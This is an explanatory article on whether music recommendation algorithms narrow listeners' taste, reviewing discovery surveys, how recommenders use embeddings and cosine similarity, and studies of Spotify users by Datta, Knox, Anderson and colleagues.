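# Music recommendation algorithms and the narrowing of taste, compared with radio, libraries and friends

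## How people find music, and what narrowing of taste can mean

Music recommendation algorithms, usually called recommender systems, choose songs by predicting what a person will play or like and ranking the options accordingly. Streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer use them to fill personal playlists, keep music playing when an album ends and decide what appears on the app's first screen. Subscribers to the large services can play any of more than 100 million tracks, too many for anyone to look through, so someone or something has to sort them.

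Critics say that this sorting narrows taste. Some mean that each listener hears more and more of one kind of music. Others mean that the whole audience ends up hearing the same few hits, or that listeners' habits become more alike. The complaint also rests on a comparison, often unstated, with older ways of finding music that people still use, such as radio, friends, record shops, public libraries and album sleeve notes. These leave out most music too. A radio station plays a short list of songs that its programmers pick, and friends pass on what they already like.

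### Where listeners say they find new music

The broad evidence on how people find music comes from surveys, most of them run by market researchers for an industry with a stake in the results. In August 2017 Nielsen, which measures American radio audiences, surveyed more than 3,000 music consumers aged 13 and over online and weighted the answers to match the US census. *Nielsen 360 Survey Finds AM/FM Radio Still Preferred Music Discovery Method* (Nicholson, 2017), published in the trade magazine MusicRow, reported that 49% discovered new music through radio, 40% through friends and relatives, 27% through online music services and 25% through social media. The shares total 141%, so people could evidently name more than one source. Excluding concerts, the same people spent 41% of their listening time on streaming and 25% on radio, so more of them credited radio with new finds than its share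 of listening would suggest.

Luminate's *A Case for Musical Serendipity!* (2024) reports that 44% of US music listeners say they find music through friends and relatives, 43% through AM/FM radio, 43% through streaming services and 36% through social media. Radio is also common among younger listeners, with 38% of Gen Z and 54% of Millennials naming it.

Radio is six points lower and streaming sixteen points higher in the later of these two surveys, but the published figures aren't comparable enough to show a change over time. Neither article prints the question, and Luminate gives no sample size. The answer option was "online music services" in one year and "streaming services" in the other, and a person who found songs on YouTube might have ticked only one of those. Even with 3,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about two points either way, so Luminate's figures for friends,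 radio and streaming are too close to rank.

The Infinite Dial, a yearly American survey by Edison Research, shows how much a question's wording matters. In 2019 Edison asked for the one source people used most often to learn about new music, and asked only those who thought it at least somewhat important to keep up. According to Radio Online's *Infinite Dial 2019 Details How Americans Discover New Music*, radio got 22% and friends and family 13%. Radio's share was lower than in 2017 because people could pick only one answer, not because radio had lost half its influence.

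MIDiA Research, a London firm that sells reports to the music business, counts the sources that people place in their top three. Its *Music discovery is not dead, just evolving* reports that nearly half of consumers included radio in 2022 and a little over a third did in late 2024. This is the best sign of a real fall, since one firm ran both surveys and scored them the same way, though two surveys make a short series. Radio was still ahead of streaming and social media among all consumers. Among 16 to 24 year olds, the order was TikTok, YouTube, streaming and then social media, and fewer than 10% named personal recommendations. That last figure is far below Luminate's 44% for friends and relatives. Part of the gap is due to age and part to the format, because a friend's tip is easy to tick on a long list and easy to leave out of a top three. Even in this age group no source dominated, and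 less than a quarter ranked TikTok first.

Bain, a consultancy that advises music marketers, found a similar spread of sources. Personalised playlists from streaming services came first in its *Music Discovery*, but 18 sources each ranked in the top three for at least 5% of US respondents.

Surveys from 2026 differ on how people find music because they cover different listeners. YouGov asked American adults whether they listened to more music than a year before, and 21% said yes. Sostav's *Зумеры слушают больше музыки, чем другие поколения* (2026), a report in the Russian marketing press, lists how that group discovers music: streaming recommendations 59%, social media and music blogs 52%, friends and relatives 48%, and radio and music television 43%. Gen Z makes up 45% of the group but only about a fifth of American adults, so these figures describe keen and mostly young listeners. YPulse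 (2026), a firm that studies young consumers, surveyed 1,500 people aged 13 to 39 in the United States and Canada in May and reports that social media is now their top channel for finding music.

RadioToday's *Younger listeners use radio to discover music* (2026) reports MIDiA Research's finding that 42% of live radio listeners aged 20 to 34 tune in to discover music, compared with 32% of live radio listeners of all ages. These percentages cover only people who already listen to live radio, so they are compatible with fewer young people listening at all. The finding comes from MIDiA's paid report *From reach to resonance*, which describes a survey of about 4,000 people a year in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada.

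| Survey | Who answered | What they could answer | Radio | Friends and family | Streaming | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, 2017 (Nicholson) | US music consumers aged 13+ | several sources | 49% | 40% | 27% | 25% |
| Infinite Dial, 2019 (Radio Online) | Americans aged 12+ who care about keeping up with music | the one source used most | 22% | 13% | – | – |
| Music 360, 2024 (Luminate) | US music listeners | several sources | 43% | 44% | 43% | 36% |
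| YouGov, 2026 (Sostav) | US adults who listen more than a year ago | several sources | 43% (with music TV) | 48% | 59% | 52% (with blogs) |

The better-documented polls agree that streaming has caught up with or passed radio as a way of playing music, which is a separate matter from finding it. In January 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,119 American adult citizens, "In which, if any, of the following formats do you listen to music?", and let them select as many as they liked. Streaming was chosen by 73% and radio by 48%. In Britain, *Audio listening in the UK 2025* (2025), by the communications regulator Ofcom, which has no commercial stake in either, gives a weekly reach of 62% for music radio and 61% for online music services, from a sample of 3,484. Among 16 to 34 year olds, 85% use an online music service every week, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. Ofcom moved its opening question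 from a mix of online and telephone interviews to an online form that year, and warns readers not to compare these reach figures with the 2024 ones. Trade surveys seldom publish enough about their methods for readers to notice such a change.

"Streaming" is also a vague answer, because it covers three kinds of listening. In listener-chosen listening, which researchers often call organic, people start from their own search, library or playlists. In algorithmic listening, a recommender system picks the songs. In editorial listening, a service's staff put together the playlists. Among British users of online music services, 55% use playlists they made themselves and 46% use mood or genre playlists that the service generates, according to Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest audio listening research* (2026). A person who ticks "streaming" on a discovery survey may have followed a friend's link,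 searched for a song from a film or let the app keep playing.

### How a recommender system picks a song

Music services base their recommendations on what listeners do. Film sites can ask for a rating out of five stars, but few music listeners rate anything. *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* (Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues, 2023), a research review that the UK government commissioned from the University of Leeds, lists playing a song without skipping it and adding it to a playlist among the main signals in a song's favour. The data can be pictured as a huge table with a row for every listener and a column for every song. Nearly all of its cells are empty, since most tracks get few plays or none.

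The key technique for recommending songs a listener hasn't played is collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in what many people play and doesn't analyse the music itself. If most of the people who play one song by a Malian guitarist also play a certain song by a Texan blues band, the system will offer the Texan song to a listener who has played only the Malian one.

Comparing whole columns of such a table is slow when there are millions of them, so engineers compress the table into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a song's position in a space where songs that people often play or list together are close. One common way to make embeddings is to give every song a random list of numbers, then go through playlists, moving songs that appear near each other slightly closer together and randomly paired songs further apart. After many passes, the songs form clusters.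 Nobody labels these clusters, but people can often recognise genres in them. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers per song, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Closeness in this space usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws each as an arrow from the origin. To get it, multiply the lists position by position, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

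cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose song X sits at (3, 4), song Y at (4, 3) and song Z at (4, −3). The arrow from the origin to each song has length 5. For X and Y, the products of the coordinates sum to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 = 25 gives a similarity of 0.96, so the two songs are near neighbours. For X and Z, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A song at (6, 8) would score 1 against X, because its arrow points the same way and the measure ignores length.

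A recommender can place a listener in the same space as the songs, most simply at the average of the songs the person has played. Someone who plays X and Y sits at (3.5, 3.5). A new song at (0, 5) then scores about 0.71 and Z scores about 0.14, so the new song ranks higher. Researchers can also use these scores to measure how broad a person's listening is. X and Y each score 0.99 against this listener's average. For someone who plays X and Z, each song scores only 0.71 against that person's average, which indicates a broader taste. Averaging can work poorly for the broader listener, because the songs nearest to the average of X and Z, at (3.5, 0.5), may resemble neither X nor Z.

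Similarity is one input to the final ranking. The chief scientist of a streaming service told the anthropologist Nick Seaver that its algorithm was "dozens and dozens" of smaller ones, and that a master program combined their outputs to choose the next song. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues explain that services also analyse the sound of recordings, read descriptions and other text about them, and may take account of the time of day or what the listener is doing. Sound analysis matters most for new releases, which have no plays for collaborative filtering to work with (engineers call this the cold-start problem). Because it does not use popularity data, it can also offset popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender system to favour works that are already popular.

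After a music service recommends songs, it retrains its system on what people play and skip. Because the recommendations influence what people play, this creates a feedback loop. Simulations of this loop have become a separate field of study.

Narrowing could happen in at least two ways. Ranking by closeness to past plays favours more of the same for each person, and learning from everybody's plays favours music that already has many. Neither result is certain, since engineers can add variety to a ranking on purpose, and the Leeds team note that users often complain about automatic playlists that lack it. Finding out whether narrowing happens takes data, and the answer depends on what researchers measure.

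### Three questions in one complaint

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical service with four users and four pieces, labelled A to D. At first, each user plays one piece, and no two users play the same one. After a recommender system arrives, all four users play A and B. Each person now hears two pieces instead of one, but the audience as a whole hears two instead of four. The recommender has therefore widened taste when measured per person and narrowed it when measured across all plays.

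Individual diversity is how wide a range of music one person hears. Collective diversity is how evenly the plays of a whole audience spread over the available works. The difference between listeners is how little one person's listening resembles another's. In the example, this difference fell to zero, because the four users began with nothing in common and finished with identical listening.

Holtz and colleagues measure individual diversity with Shannon entropy, a standard formula that takes the share s of a person's plays that goes to each item and adds up −s × log(s) over all the items. With logarithms to base 2, a person who plays one item scores 0, a person who divides their plays equally between two scores 1, and a person who divides them equally among four scores 2. Applying the same formula to everyone's pooled plays gives collective diversity on the same scale. If every listener counts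 equally, collective diversity equals average individual diversity plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between listeners.

| What the four people play | Individual diversity | Collective diversity | Difference between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AB; AB; AB; AB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB; AB; CD; CD | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ABCD; ABCD; ABCD; ABCD | 2 | 2 | 0 |

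The top two rows are the example from Holtz and colleagues. The other two show how little can be learned from any one column. In the bottom row, everybody hears everything, so everybody is alike. Few people would call that narrow, yet the collective score is the same as in the top row, where each person knows a single work. The sum also implies that if an audience's plays become concentrated on fewer works, individuals have narrowed, become more alike, or both. If every individual narrows while the audience's total spread stays the same, their listening must have become less alike.

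Real studies are rarely this easy to compare, because researchers choose different measures and count different things. A listener who goes from ten techno tracks to a hundred hears many more songs but no more genres, and in an embedding those hundred tracks would be points in one small neighbourhood. Holtz and colleagues counted podcast categories, of which Spotify then had thirteen.

This helps explain why the wider research on recommenders has no settled answer. According to Holtz and colleagues, most of the older work in economics and management looked at sales, and many of those researchers argued that recommenders make each person's consumption more diverse but total consumption less diverse, as in the four-user example. Later field experiments had mixed results. Claussen and colleagues found in 2019 that personalisation on a website reduced individual diversity, including in parts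 of the site that were not personalised. In the same year, Lee and Hosanagar found a neutral or positive effect on individual diversity and a fall in overall diversity. Holtz and colleagues think such disagreements come partly from how researchers measure diversity, and partly from differences between algorithms and settings.

### Where the worry comes from

The most famous version of the complaint is *The Filter Bubble* (2011), in which the American internet activist Eli Pariser argued that search engines and social networks had begun to show each user a private version of the world, based on past clicks. Users did not choose to enter this bubble, he said, and could not see what it left out. His main concern was news and democratic debate. Applied to music, his argument implies that each person's range will shrink and that listeners will differ more from one another.

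Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, made close to the opposite complaint in *Filterworld: How Algorithms Flattened Culture* (2024). He argues that feeds reward whatever holds the attention of the most people, that artists and businesses then shape their work to suit the feeds, and that songs, cafés and clothes around the world come to look and sound alike. If he is right, collective diversity should fall and listeners should come to resemble one another more. Pariser's bubble and Chayka's flattening could both shrink what one person hears, but critics who cite the two together have usually not noticed that they conflict over whether listeners are drifting apart or together, and cannot both be right about the same music over the same years.

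In *Mood Machine* (2025), which draws on interviews with former Spotify employees and on internal documents, the music journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify had steered people towards background listening through playlists for moods and activities. She also reported that it had stocked some of these playlists with cheap music from production companies, released under invented artist names. She criticised a scheme in which labels and artists accept lower royalties for extra algorithmic exposure, an arrangement with a long history in radio. Her argument is more about money and attention than about range. Data on plays cannot easily settle her point about attention, because a listener could hear many different tracks in a year of sleep and study playlists, score well on any entropy measure and still fit her description of somebody who has stopped paying attention to music.

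In its article on discovery, the market research firm MIDiA Research warns of an "algorithmic bubble" in which each user gets a private mix and finds it harder to share music with other fans. The firm's *Why music's next discovery engine might be radio* (2026) describes tired listeners turning to stations like NTS in London, where DJs choose the records. It is an opinion piece that advertises the firm's paid report on radio, so it is better evidence of the mood in the industry than of what recommenders do.

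In 2021 the British House of Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport published the results of an inquiry into the economics of music streaming. According to Hesmondhalgh and colleagues, who quote its report, several submissions warned that biased algorithms could "reduce new music discovery, homogenise taste and disempower self-releasing artists". Many musicians and other creators objected to the systems' secrecy and asked for oversight. Some feared that a system based on worldwide play counts would favour artists from countries with more people than Britain. The committee asked the government to commission research into how the services' algorithms affect music consumption, and the government gave the job to its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

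### What the Leeds review found missing

The Centre's first step was the Leeds review, published in February 2023. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues had expected to connect two bodies of work but found that the people in them hardly collaborated. Computer scientists explain clearly how recommenders work and are strict about evidence, but they tend to treat every problem as technical. Scholars in the social sciences and humanities ask broader questions about culture and power, and their writing on music recommendation is markedly pessimistic. But many of them know little about how the systems work and have little concrete evidence for their claims. The review attributes much of this to a lack of access, since streaming companies guard their data and designs.

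The gaps listed in the review make the charge against streaming harder to judge. The review found very little public research on how real music recommenders, as opposed to idealised models, are designed and operate. It also found very little sustained work on how these systems affect music markets and the experience of listening, or on how users understand them. Studies of bias and diversity mostly relied on simulations with limited datasets, or came from streaming company employees using data that outsiders cannot see. Public user studies and large experiments with real listeners were rare. The experiment by Holtz and colleagues is one of the exceptions, and four of its six authors worked at Spotify.

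Another gap is in how researchers measure success. Spotify researchers who studied the trade-off between pleasing listeners and being fair to lesser-known artists measured satisfaction by how many tracks a user played from a recommended set, without asking users anything. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues cite a survey of the field, according to which computer scientists "way too often" neglect the listener's own perceptions. This kind of measure would count a person as satisfied even if they had only left a bland playlist running while washing up.

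The review also found that much of the public argument about algorithms was misdirected. Musicians who complained to the committee about them were often complaining about playlists, and the most influential playlists, such as Spotify's *RapCaviar*, are chosen by human editors and are broadly the same for every listener. Leaving a song off *RapCaviar* is an editorial decision of a kind that radio programmers have made for decades. *Discover Weekly*, by contrast, is generated by a recommender system and differs for every user. Some lists are hard to classify from outside. The Leeds team, for example, could not tell whether software or staff had chosen the list of popular new releases on Spotify's home page.

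## Listeners who moved from owned music to Spotify, 2014 to 2015

People who bought their music in 2013 paid for every extra song or album, while a Spotify subscriber paid about $10 a month and could play more artists at no extra cost. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) compared what several hundred people played before and after they switched from owned music to Spotify. Their listening became broader, and about half of the initial rise in the number of artists they heard remained after six months.

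### The panel

Datta and colleagues took their data from a tracking service because Spotify's own logs don't show whether a person has started listening more or has only moved over from iTunes. The service, which asked not to be named, logs what its members play on more than 100 devices and programs and recommends music to them in return. In April 2014 the researchers collected the names of recently active members from the service's website and drew a random sample of 5,003. They could obtain listening data from January 2013 to August 2015 for 4,033 of them. After removing very short tracks and songs that people skipped before the halfway point, they had 114 million plays.

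The researchers counted people as adopters only if they had gone at least 45 days without Spotify and had been using iTunes or one of three programs that mainly play a person's own files and CDs (Winamp, Windows Media Player and foobar2000). During the 62 weeks from the end of May 2014, 507 people who met these conditions took up Spotify and 1,471 did not. The researchers excluded the other members, most of whom already used Spotify or had never used one of the main programs for owned music.

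Before the switch, the adopters played more songs than the non-adopters but fewer artists, and less music that was new to them. The 100 most popular artists in their region accounted for 24% of their plays, against 15% for the non-adopters. To avoid confusing these differences with the effect of Spotify, the researchers used age, earlier listening and other characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to adopt, then paired adopters with non-adopters who had been about as likely to. This gave them 448 pairs.

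They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopters' listening with the change in their matches' listening. Suppose a woman hears 20 artists a week, takes up Spotify in October and then hears 30. Her match hears 20 artists a week before October and 24 afterwards, perhaps because many albums come out in the autumn. The woman's number rises by 50% and her match's by 20%. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated effect of Spotify is a 25% rise. The real calculation covers all 896 people and 62 weeks at once, with a separate baseline for each person and an adjustment for each week.

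The result depends on the assumption that, without Spotify, each adopter's listening would have changed in the same way as their match's. Datta and colleagues tested this by pretending that each adopter had switched halfway through the period before the real switch. They found no effect of this imaginary switch on any of their 22 measures.

### More plays and more artists

The table shows the changes the researchers attribute to taking up Spotify. Percentages are relative changes, and the last four rows are changes in an index or a share.

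| Weekly measure | First two weeks | Weeks 2 to 24 | Week 25 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played on all tracked players | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Songs played on iTunes | −21% | −27% | −28% |
| Different artists | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different songs | +49% | +30% | +31% |
| Different genres | +43% | +23% | +22% |
| Concentration on favourite artists (0.20 before) | −0.062 | −0.032 | −0.035 |
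| Share of artists who are in the regional top 100 (0.17 before) | −0.028 | −0.015 | −0.012 |
| Share of artists new to the listener (0.15 before) | +0.14 | +0.045 | +0.032 |
| Share of new artists played more than once (0.60 before) | −0.093 | −0.044 | −0.040 |

Part of the early surge was due to novelty. The increase in listeners' total plays kept shrinking, but the increase in the number of different artists they played levelled off at about a third. They also played less and less music from iTunes and the other programs for owned music.

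Anyone who plays more music will probably hear more artists, even if their taste hasn't changed, so the researchers also measured how evenly people spread their plays. They used the Herfindahl index, which squares each artist's share of a person's plays and adds up the squares. A person who plays one artist all week scores 1, and a person who divides the week equally among five artists scores 0.20. In the long run the adopters' average fell from 0.20 to about 0.165, the score for roughly six equal artists. The change is modest, and some of it may come from the extra plays themselves. The index tends to drop when people listen more, since a week with a single play always scores 1.

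Kiger (2018), in *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes*, an article from Stanford's business school, where Bronnenberg is a professor, describes a 7% decline in users' consumption of superstar artists. But the measure is the share of the artists a person heard who were in the top 100, regardless of how often the person played them. With 32% more artists and a star share of 15.8%, a listener who used to hear 100 artists, 17 of them stars, would now hear 132, about 21 of them stars. This estimate is rough because it combines averages, but it suggests that adopters heard more stars as well as more obscure artists. The long-run fall in the share was also only marginally significant.

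### New music, and who gained most

In their first two weeks on Spotify, nearly 30% of the artists that adopters played were new to them, about twice the usual share. After half a year the share was still about 18%. An artist counted as new if it had not appeared in that person's log since January 2013, so some of these artists may have been familiar from the radio or friends.

People also became less likely to replay new artists, playing 60% of them more than once before Spotify and about 56% in the long run. One would expect this when trying music is free, since people sample music they would never have paid for. Datta and colleagues also measured the ratio of plays of each person's favourite new song over the following eight weeks to plays of that person's most-played song overall, new or old. This ratio rose by 0.049 in the long run, which they take as a sign that the best discoveries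 had become more valuable. It may instead have risen because old favourites were getting fewer plays. For artists, the same ratio showed no lasting change.

The share of new artists rose by about 5 percentage points among adopters whose earlier plays were more concentrated than the median, and by about 2 among the rest. The researchers conclude that the price of music, rather than a lack of curiosity, had held back many narrow listeners. Listeners over 22, the median age, also gained more than younger ones. People on Spotify's free plan discovered about as much as those who seemed to be paying. The researchers identified free users by 30-second gaps between songs, where advertisements would fit.

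### Cheap access and recommendation are different things

These results show the effect of gaining access to Spotify, not whether its recommendations narrow taste. A person who joined in 2014 could choose freely among some 30 million songs, with search, playlists and recommendations to help. iTunes sold about as many songs, but on Spotify trying one more cost nothing extra. Datta and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the effect, but they say their data can't separate it from features such as personalised recommendations. Their logs record the song, the time and the player, but not whether the listener searched for the song or a playlist served it up. Spotify's own researchers made that distinction in a study published in 2020.

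Spotify's main improvements to its recommendations came in the last 16 weeks of the data, and *Discover Weekly*, its personalised playlist of unfamiliar songs, started only 12 days before the end. When the researchers left out those final weeks, their results hardly changed. So the gain in variety did not depend on the newer recommender, though the playlists and suggestions that Spotify already offered could still have contributed. The tracking service also recommended music, so both adopters and non-adopters had a recommender from the start.

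For the same reason, the study is weak evidence about streaming today. Its results could occur even if the recommender narrows listening slightly, because free access could widen it a great deal. The study also compares Spotify with music people had bought, while critics who miss the radio or the record shop want it compared with those.

### How far the panel stands for other listeners

The adopters were on average 22 years old, and about three quarters of the users in the analysis were male. The panel listened mainly to rock, pop and metal. All its members had installed software to log their music, so they may well be keener to explore than the average subscriber, which would make the gains look too large. But the adopters had been more mainstream than the non-adopters before the switch, and those with the narrowest listening gained most.

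Panel members averaged about three hours of logged music a day. Nielsen estimated total music listening in the United States at 3.6 hours a day at the time, so the panel's use was heavy only compared with typical listening on computers and phones. The tracking service doesn't record FM radio, so if an adopter replaced radio with Spotify, the log would show an increase even if total listening stayed the same. The 49% rise in plays is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much more music people heard.

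Matching also can't account for changes of mood. Someone may take up Spotify because they have just become excited about music, in which case their listening would have broadened anyway. Datta and colleagues also dropped the non-adopters and compared early adopters with people who adopted later. The estimates were nearly identical, with a medium-term coefficient for the number of artists of 0.26 instead of 0.27. This makes it less likely that adopters were a different kind of person, but it doesn't rule out a burst of enthusiasm that both early and late adopters could have had when they joined.

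Coavoux and Aussant (2025) matched users and non-users of streaming platforms in a French survey from 2018, and also found that the users had more diverse and more cosmopolitan tastes in music, films and television. The effect was much larger for television series than for music. Using a survey avoids the self-selected membership of a music-tracking service, but a single survey can't show what people listened to before they started streaming.

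### Did the new users grow more alike?

Knox and Datta found in a working paper, *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), that adopting Spotify also made listeners more similar to one another. They compared pairs of listeners around the time of adoption, again with a difference-in-differences design, and measured how much each pair had in common.

Knox and Datta then split the effect into two parts, because people who hear more music will overlap more by chance alone. If two people each pick 10 artists at random from a catalogue of 100, they will have one in common on average. If each picks 20, they will have four in common on average. Suppose each goes from 10 artists to 20 after joining a streaming service, and they share three. They have more in common than before, but less than chance would produce with their larger selections. *Streaming Services and the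 Homogenization of Music Consumption* reported this pattern. After adjusting for the larger amount of music, Knox and Datta found that Spotify made listeners less similar. Both effects grew over time and were stronger for heavy users.

Two colleagues looking for a band to talk about would notice the raw overlap, but the adjusted figure is the better guide to whether Spotify pushed everyone towards the same songs. On that evidence, it did not.

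The project's main result has changed over time, however. An earlier abstract of *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior*, by Knox, Datta and Bronnenberg, reported strong evidence that Spotify made listeners less similar, and that the effect lasted at least five months. A change of measure might explain the reversal, since the result in the 2020 paper goes either way depending on the adjustment. *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (Knox and Datta, 2023) instead examines whether Spotify makes people more alike by concentrating their listening on the artists it promotes.

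The Marketing Science Institute, which issued that version and helped to fund the 2018 study, also published a short summary that appears to describe the study's results. According to MSI's *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, listeners become more alike and promoted artists benefit, while listening expands and aggregate diversity stays largely unchanged. MSI says algorithms appear to be the cause, but a before-and-after comparison of Spotify users can't establish that. Spotify also promotes artists through playlists that are the same for everybody. *Today's Top Hits*, Spotify's most popular playlist when the project began, had 18 million followers.

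The combination fits the entropy sum, in which listeners have become more alike if each person's range widens while the total spread stays the same. The fit is only approximate because the measures in these papers differ from entropy.

The later work weakens Datta and colleagues' 2018 suggestion that wider individual listening could help smaller artists and labels compete on more equal terms. They measured each person's listening week by week, but not the combined plays of the whole audience. If the diversity of those combined plays barely changed, much of what individuals added to their listening was music that other people were already playing.

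## Chosen and programmed listening on Spotify, 2019

Spotify records where every play began, whether in a search, a saved album or a playlist that the service supplied. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used such records to compare the music people chose for themselves with the music Spotify programmed for them. Nearly every subscriber's programmed listening was less varied than their chosen listening. All five authors worked at Spotify, one of them jointly with the University of Toronto, and they did not claim that programmed listening had narrowed anyone's taste.

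The main data cover the first 28 days of July 2019, so each day of the week appears four times. More than 100 million paid subscribers played songs about 70 billion times in that period, or roughly 25 plays a day each. The researchers excluded users of the free version, which limits skipping and the choice of songs on demand. In a separate check, they found that free users' chosen listening was much narrower than subscribers', which they attributed to those limits.

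### What counted as programmed

Plays counted as chosen if they came from a search, the person's own collection or a playlist made by another user. Searches counted even though software ranks the results, because the person had typed the query. Programmed plays came from personalised playlists such as *Discover Weekly*, radio stations that software builds around one starting song, editorial playlists and charts. All of these sources keep playing songs without any further choice by the listener.

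The line between chosen and programmed listening is a little arbitrary. Playing a stranger's playlist counts as chosen, while playing an almost identical one by a Spotify editor counts as programmed. The paper often describes programmed listening as driven by algorithms, but the category also includes charts and hand-picked playlists, which are not recommender systems, and the main comparison does not separate them from the rest.

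### Scoring a listener's range

The researchers measured how different two songs are using a Spotify embedding that represents each song as 40 numbers. Spotify makes the embedding with word2vec, a program first written for text, by treating each playlist as a document and each song as a word. It trains the program to predict a song from its neighbours in a playlist. The training data was more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users, that remained after Spotify removed those that were too short, too long or out of date.

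A person's range then comes from the generalist-specialist score, which Anderson had earlier used with Isaac Waller to study users of the discussion site Reddit. If a person plays song 1 w₁ times, song 2 w₂ times and so on, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the songs' positions, the person's average position μ is

μ = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

and the score is the average cosine similarity between that position and each song played:

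GS = (w₁cos(s₁, μ) + w₂cos(s₂, μ) + … + wₙcos(sₙ, μ)) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If a person plays two songs equally often, and the songs' arrows are equally long and 20 degrees apart, the average lies 10 degrees from each. The score is the cosine of 10 degrees, or 0.985. If the arrows are 90 degrees apart, each is 45 degrees from the average and the score is 0.707. A lower score therefore means wider listening. The researchers call people with low scores generalists and those with high scores specialists.

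The score also depends on how often each song is played. A person who plays one of the two right-angled songs nine times and the other once scores 0.91, close to a specialist's score, because the average is close to the song played more often. Four songs all at right angles to one another, played equally, give 0.5. The scores of busy Spotify listeners centred on about that value, although there were both very wide and very narrow listeners at every level of activity.

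Entropy, the measure Holtz and colleagues used, would not capture all of this. In the slides for a talk on the study, Anderson and colleagues compare a person who plays two Beatles songs and John Lennon's "Imagine" ten times each with a person who plays Slayer, Enya and Miles Davis ten times each. Both divide their plays equally among three songs, so both have an entropy of 1.58, but the second person's songs are much less alike. In practice the measures often agree. The score tended to fall as the entropy of each user's genres rose, with a correlation of −0.77.

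The score measures only how diverse each person's own listening is. Two people could each score 0.98, one listening to Bach and the other to reggaeton, and have no music in common. The score also depends on other people's habits, since songs count as far apart only if few users put them on the same playlists. A person who loves both metal and choral music would appear to have narrower taste if mixing the two became fashionable.

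Listening widely is also different from hearing new songs, since someone who spends a year replaying fifty very different old favourites counts as a generalist. Mok, Way and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019 and found a correlation of only 0.19 between how widely people ranged and how often they played a song for the first time. Listeners under 25 ranged more widely than those over 45, particularly in the later years, but discovered fewer songs.

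### The gap, and what could produce it

Anderson and colleagues gave each subscriber one score for chosen plays and another for programmed plays. For the vast majority, the programmed score was higher, meaning their programmed listening was narrower. The researchers' slides give the example of a user who scored 0.40 for chosen plays and 0.80 for programmed ones. Six equally played songs whose vectors are at right angles to one another would score about 0.40, and two equally played songs 74 degrees apart would score 0.80. The researchers published the full comparison as a heat map but did not give the average gap, so its typical size is hard to state.

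People aged 45 and over had narrower chosen listening and wider programmed listening than people aged 18 to 24. Some combinations of scores for chosen and programmed listening were about seven times as common in one age group as in the other. Men and women hardly differed.

Part of the gap could come from sample size. A few songs always lie fairly close to their own average, and a single song lies exactly on it and scores 1. A subscriber who would score 0.50 over thousands of songs would score about 0.57 on ten plays drawn at random from the same taste. If someone mostly plays their own library and only occasionally turns on a radio station, their radio listening would therefore seem narrower, even if the radio drew on exactly the same mix. The paper describes no adjustment for this in the comparison. The effect shrinks with more plays, so it probably can't explain a difference as large as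 the one in the slides, but the heat map includes light users of both kinds of listening.

Another part of the difference arises because recommenders select similar songs and the score measures similarity. A radio station built around one Nina Simone song is meant to play similar music. An editorial playlist of 1990s hip-hop is also meant to contain similar songs, even if they are chosen without software.

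People may also turn to programmed listening when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they feel curious. Anderson and colleagues give this as one possible explanation, but say recommendations may equally push people towards narrower listening. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Programmed sessions can widen a person's listening as a whole even if each session is narrow. Suppose someone chooses two folk songs 20 degrees apart and scores 0.985. A playlist then adds two jazz songs that are 10 degrees apart but at right angles to the folk, and the person plays all four equally. The programmed plays alone score 0.996, which is narrower than the chosen ones, but all four together score 0.70. Comparing chosen with programmed plays would count this person as evidence of narrowing, although the playlist introduced them to jazz.

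### How range changed over a year

Comparing the same people over time comes closer to showing whether their listening narrows. The researchers took the first 28 days of every month from July 2018 to July 2019 and ranked each subscriber's score against those of people who had played a similar number of songs that month. A person's rank in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their rank a month later and at 0.56 with their rank a year later. The first rank therefore accounted for about 31% of the variation in the last one (0.56 squared). Much of the change in rank had already happened within one month, which suggests that four weeks of plays are a noisy sample of a person's taste. The widest and narrowest listeners were the most likely to keep similar ranks. Anderson and colleagues conclude that range is an inherent trait of how a person listens. They also suggest that a listener's first weeks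 on Spotify may matter a great deal, though they did not test this.

The correlation between ranks can't detect a narrowing shared equally by all subscribers, because their ranks would stay the same. Mok and colleagues ranked each week against weeks from all four years of their data, so their method could detect a shared change. Their youngest listeners started out relatively narrow and widened between 2016 and 2019, while those over 45 became the narrowest group. This is some evidence against a steady narrowing of everyone. But the sample included only people who subscribed in every month of the four years, and in the data of Anderson and colleagues, people who left Spotify tended to be narrower listeners.

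Anderson and colleagues compared subscribers whose range had widened between the two Julys with those whose range had narrowed. Those whose range had widened played relatively more from their own collections and playlists, and less from radio stations, editorial playlists and charts. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people widen their listening by moving towards music they pick themselves. Plays from radio stations, which software generates, were also lower, so staff playlists and charts can't be the whole explanation.

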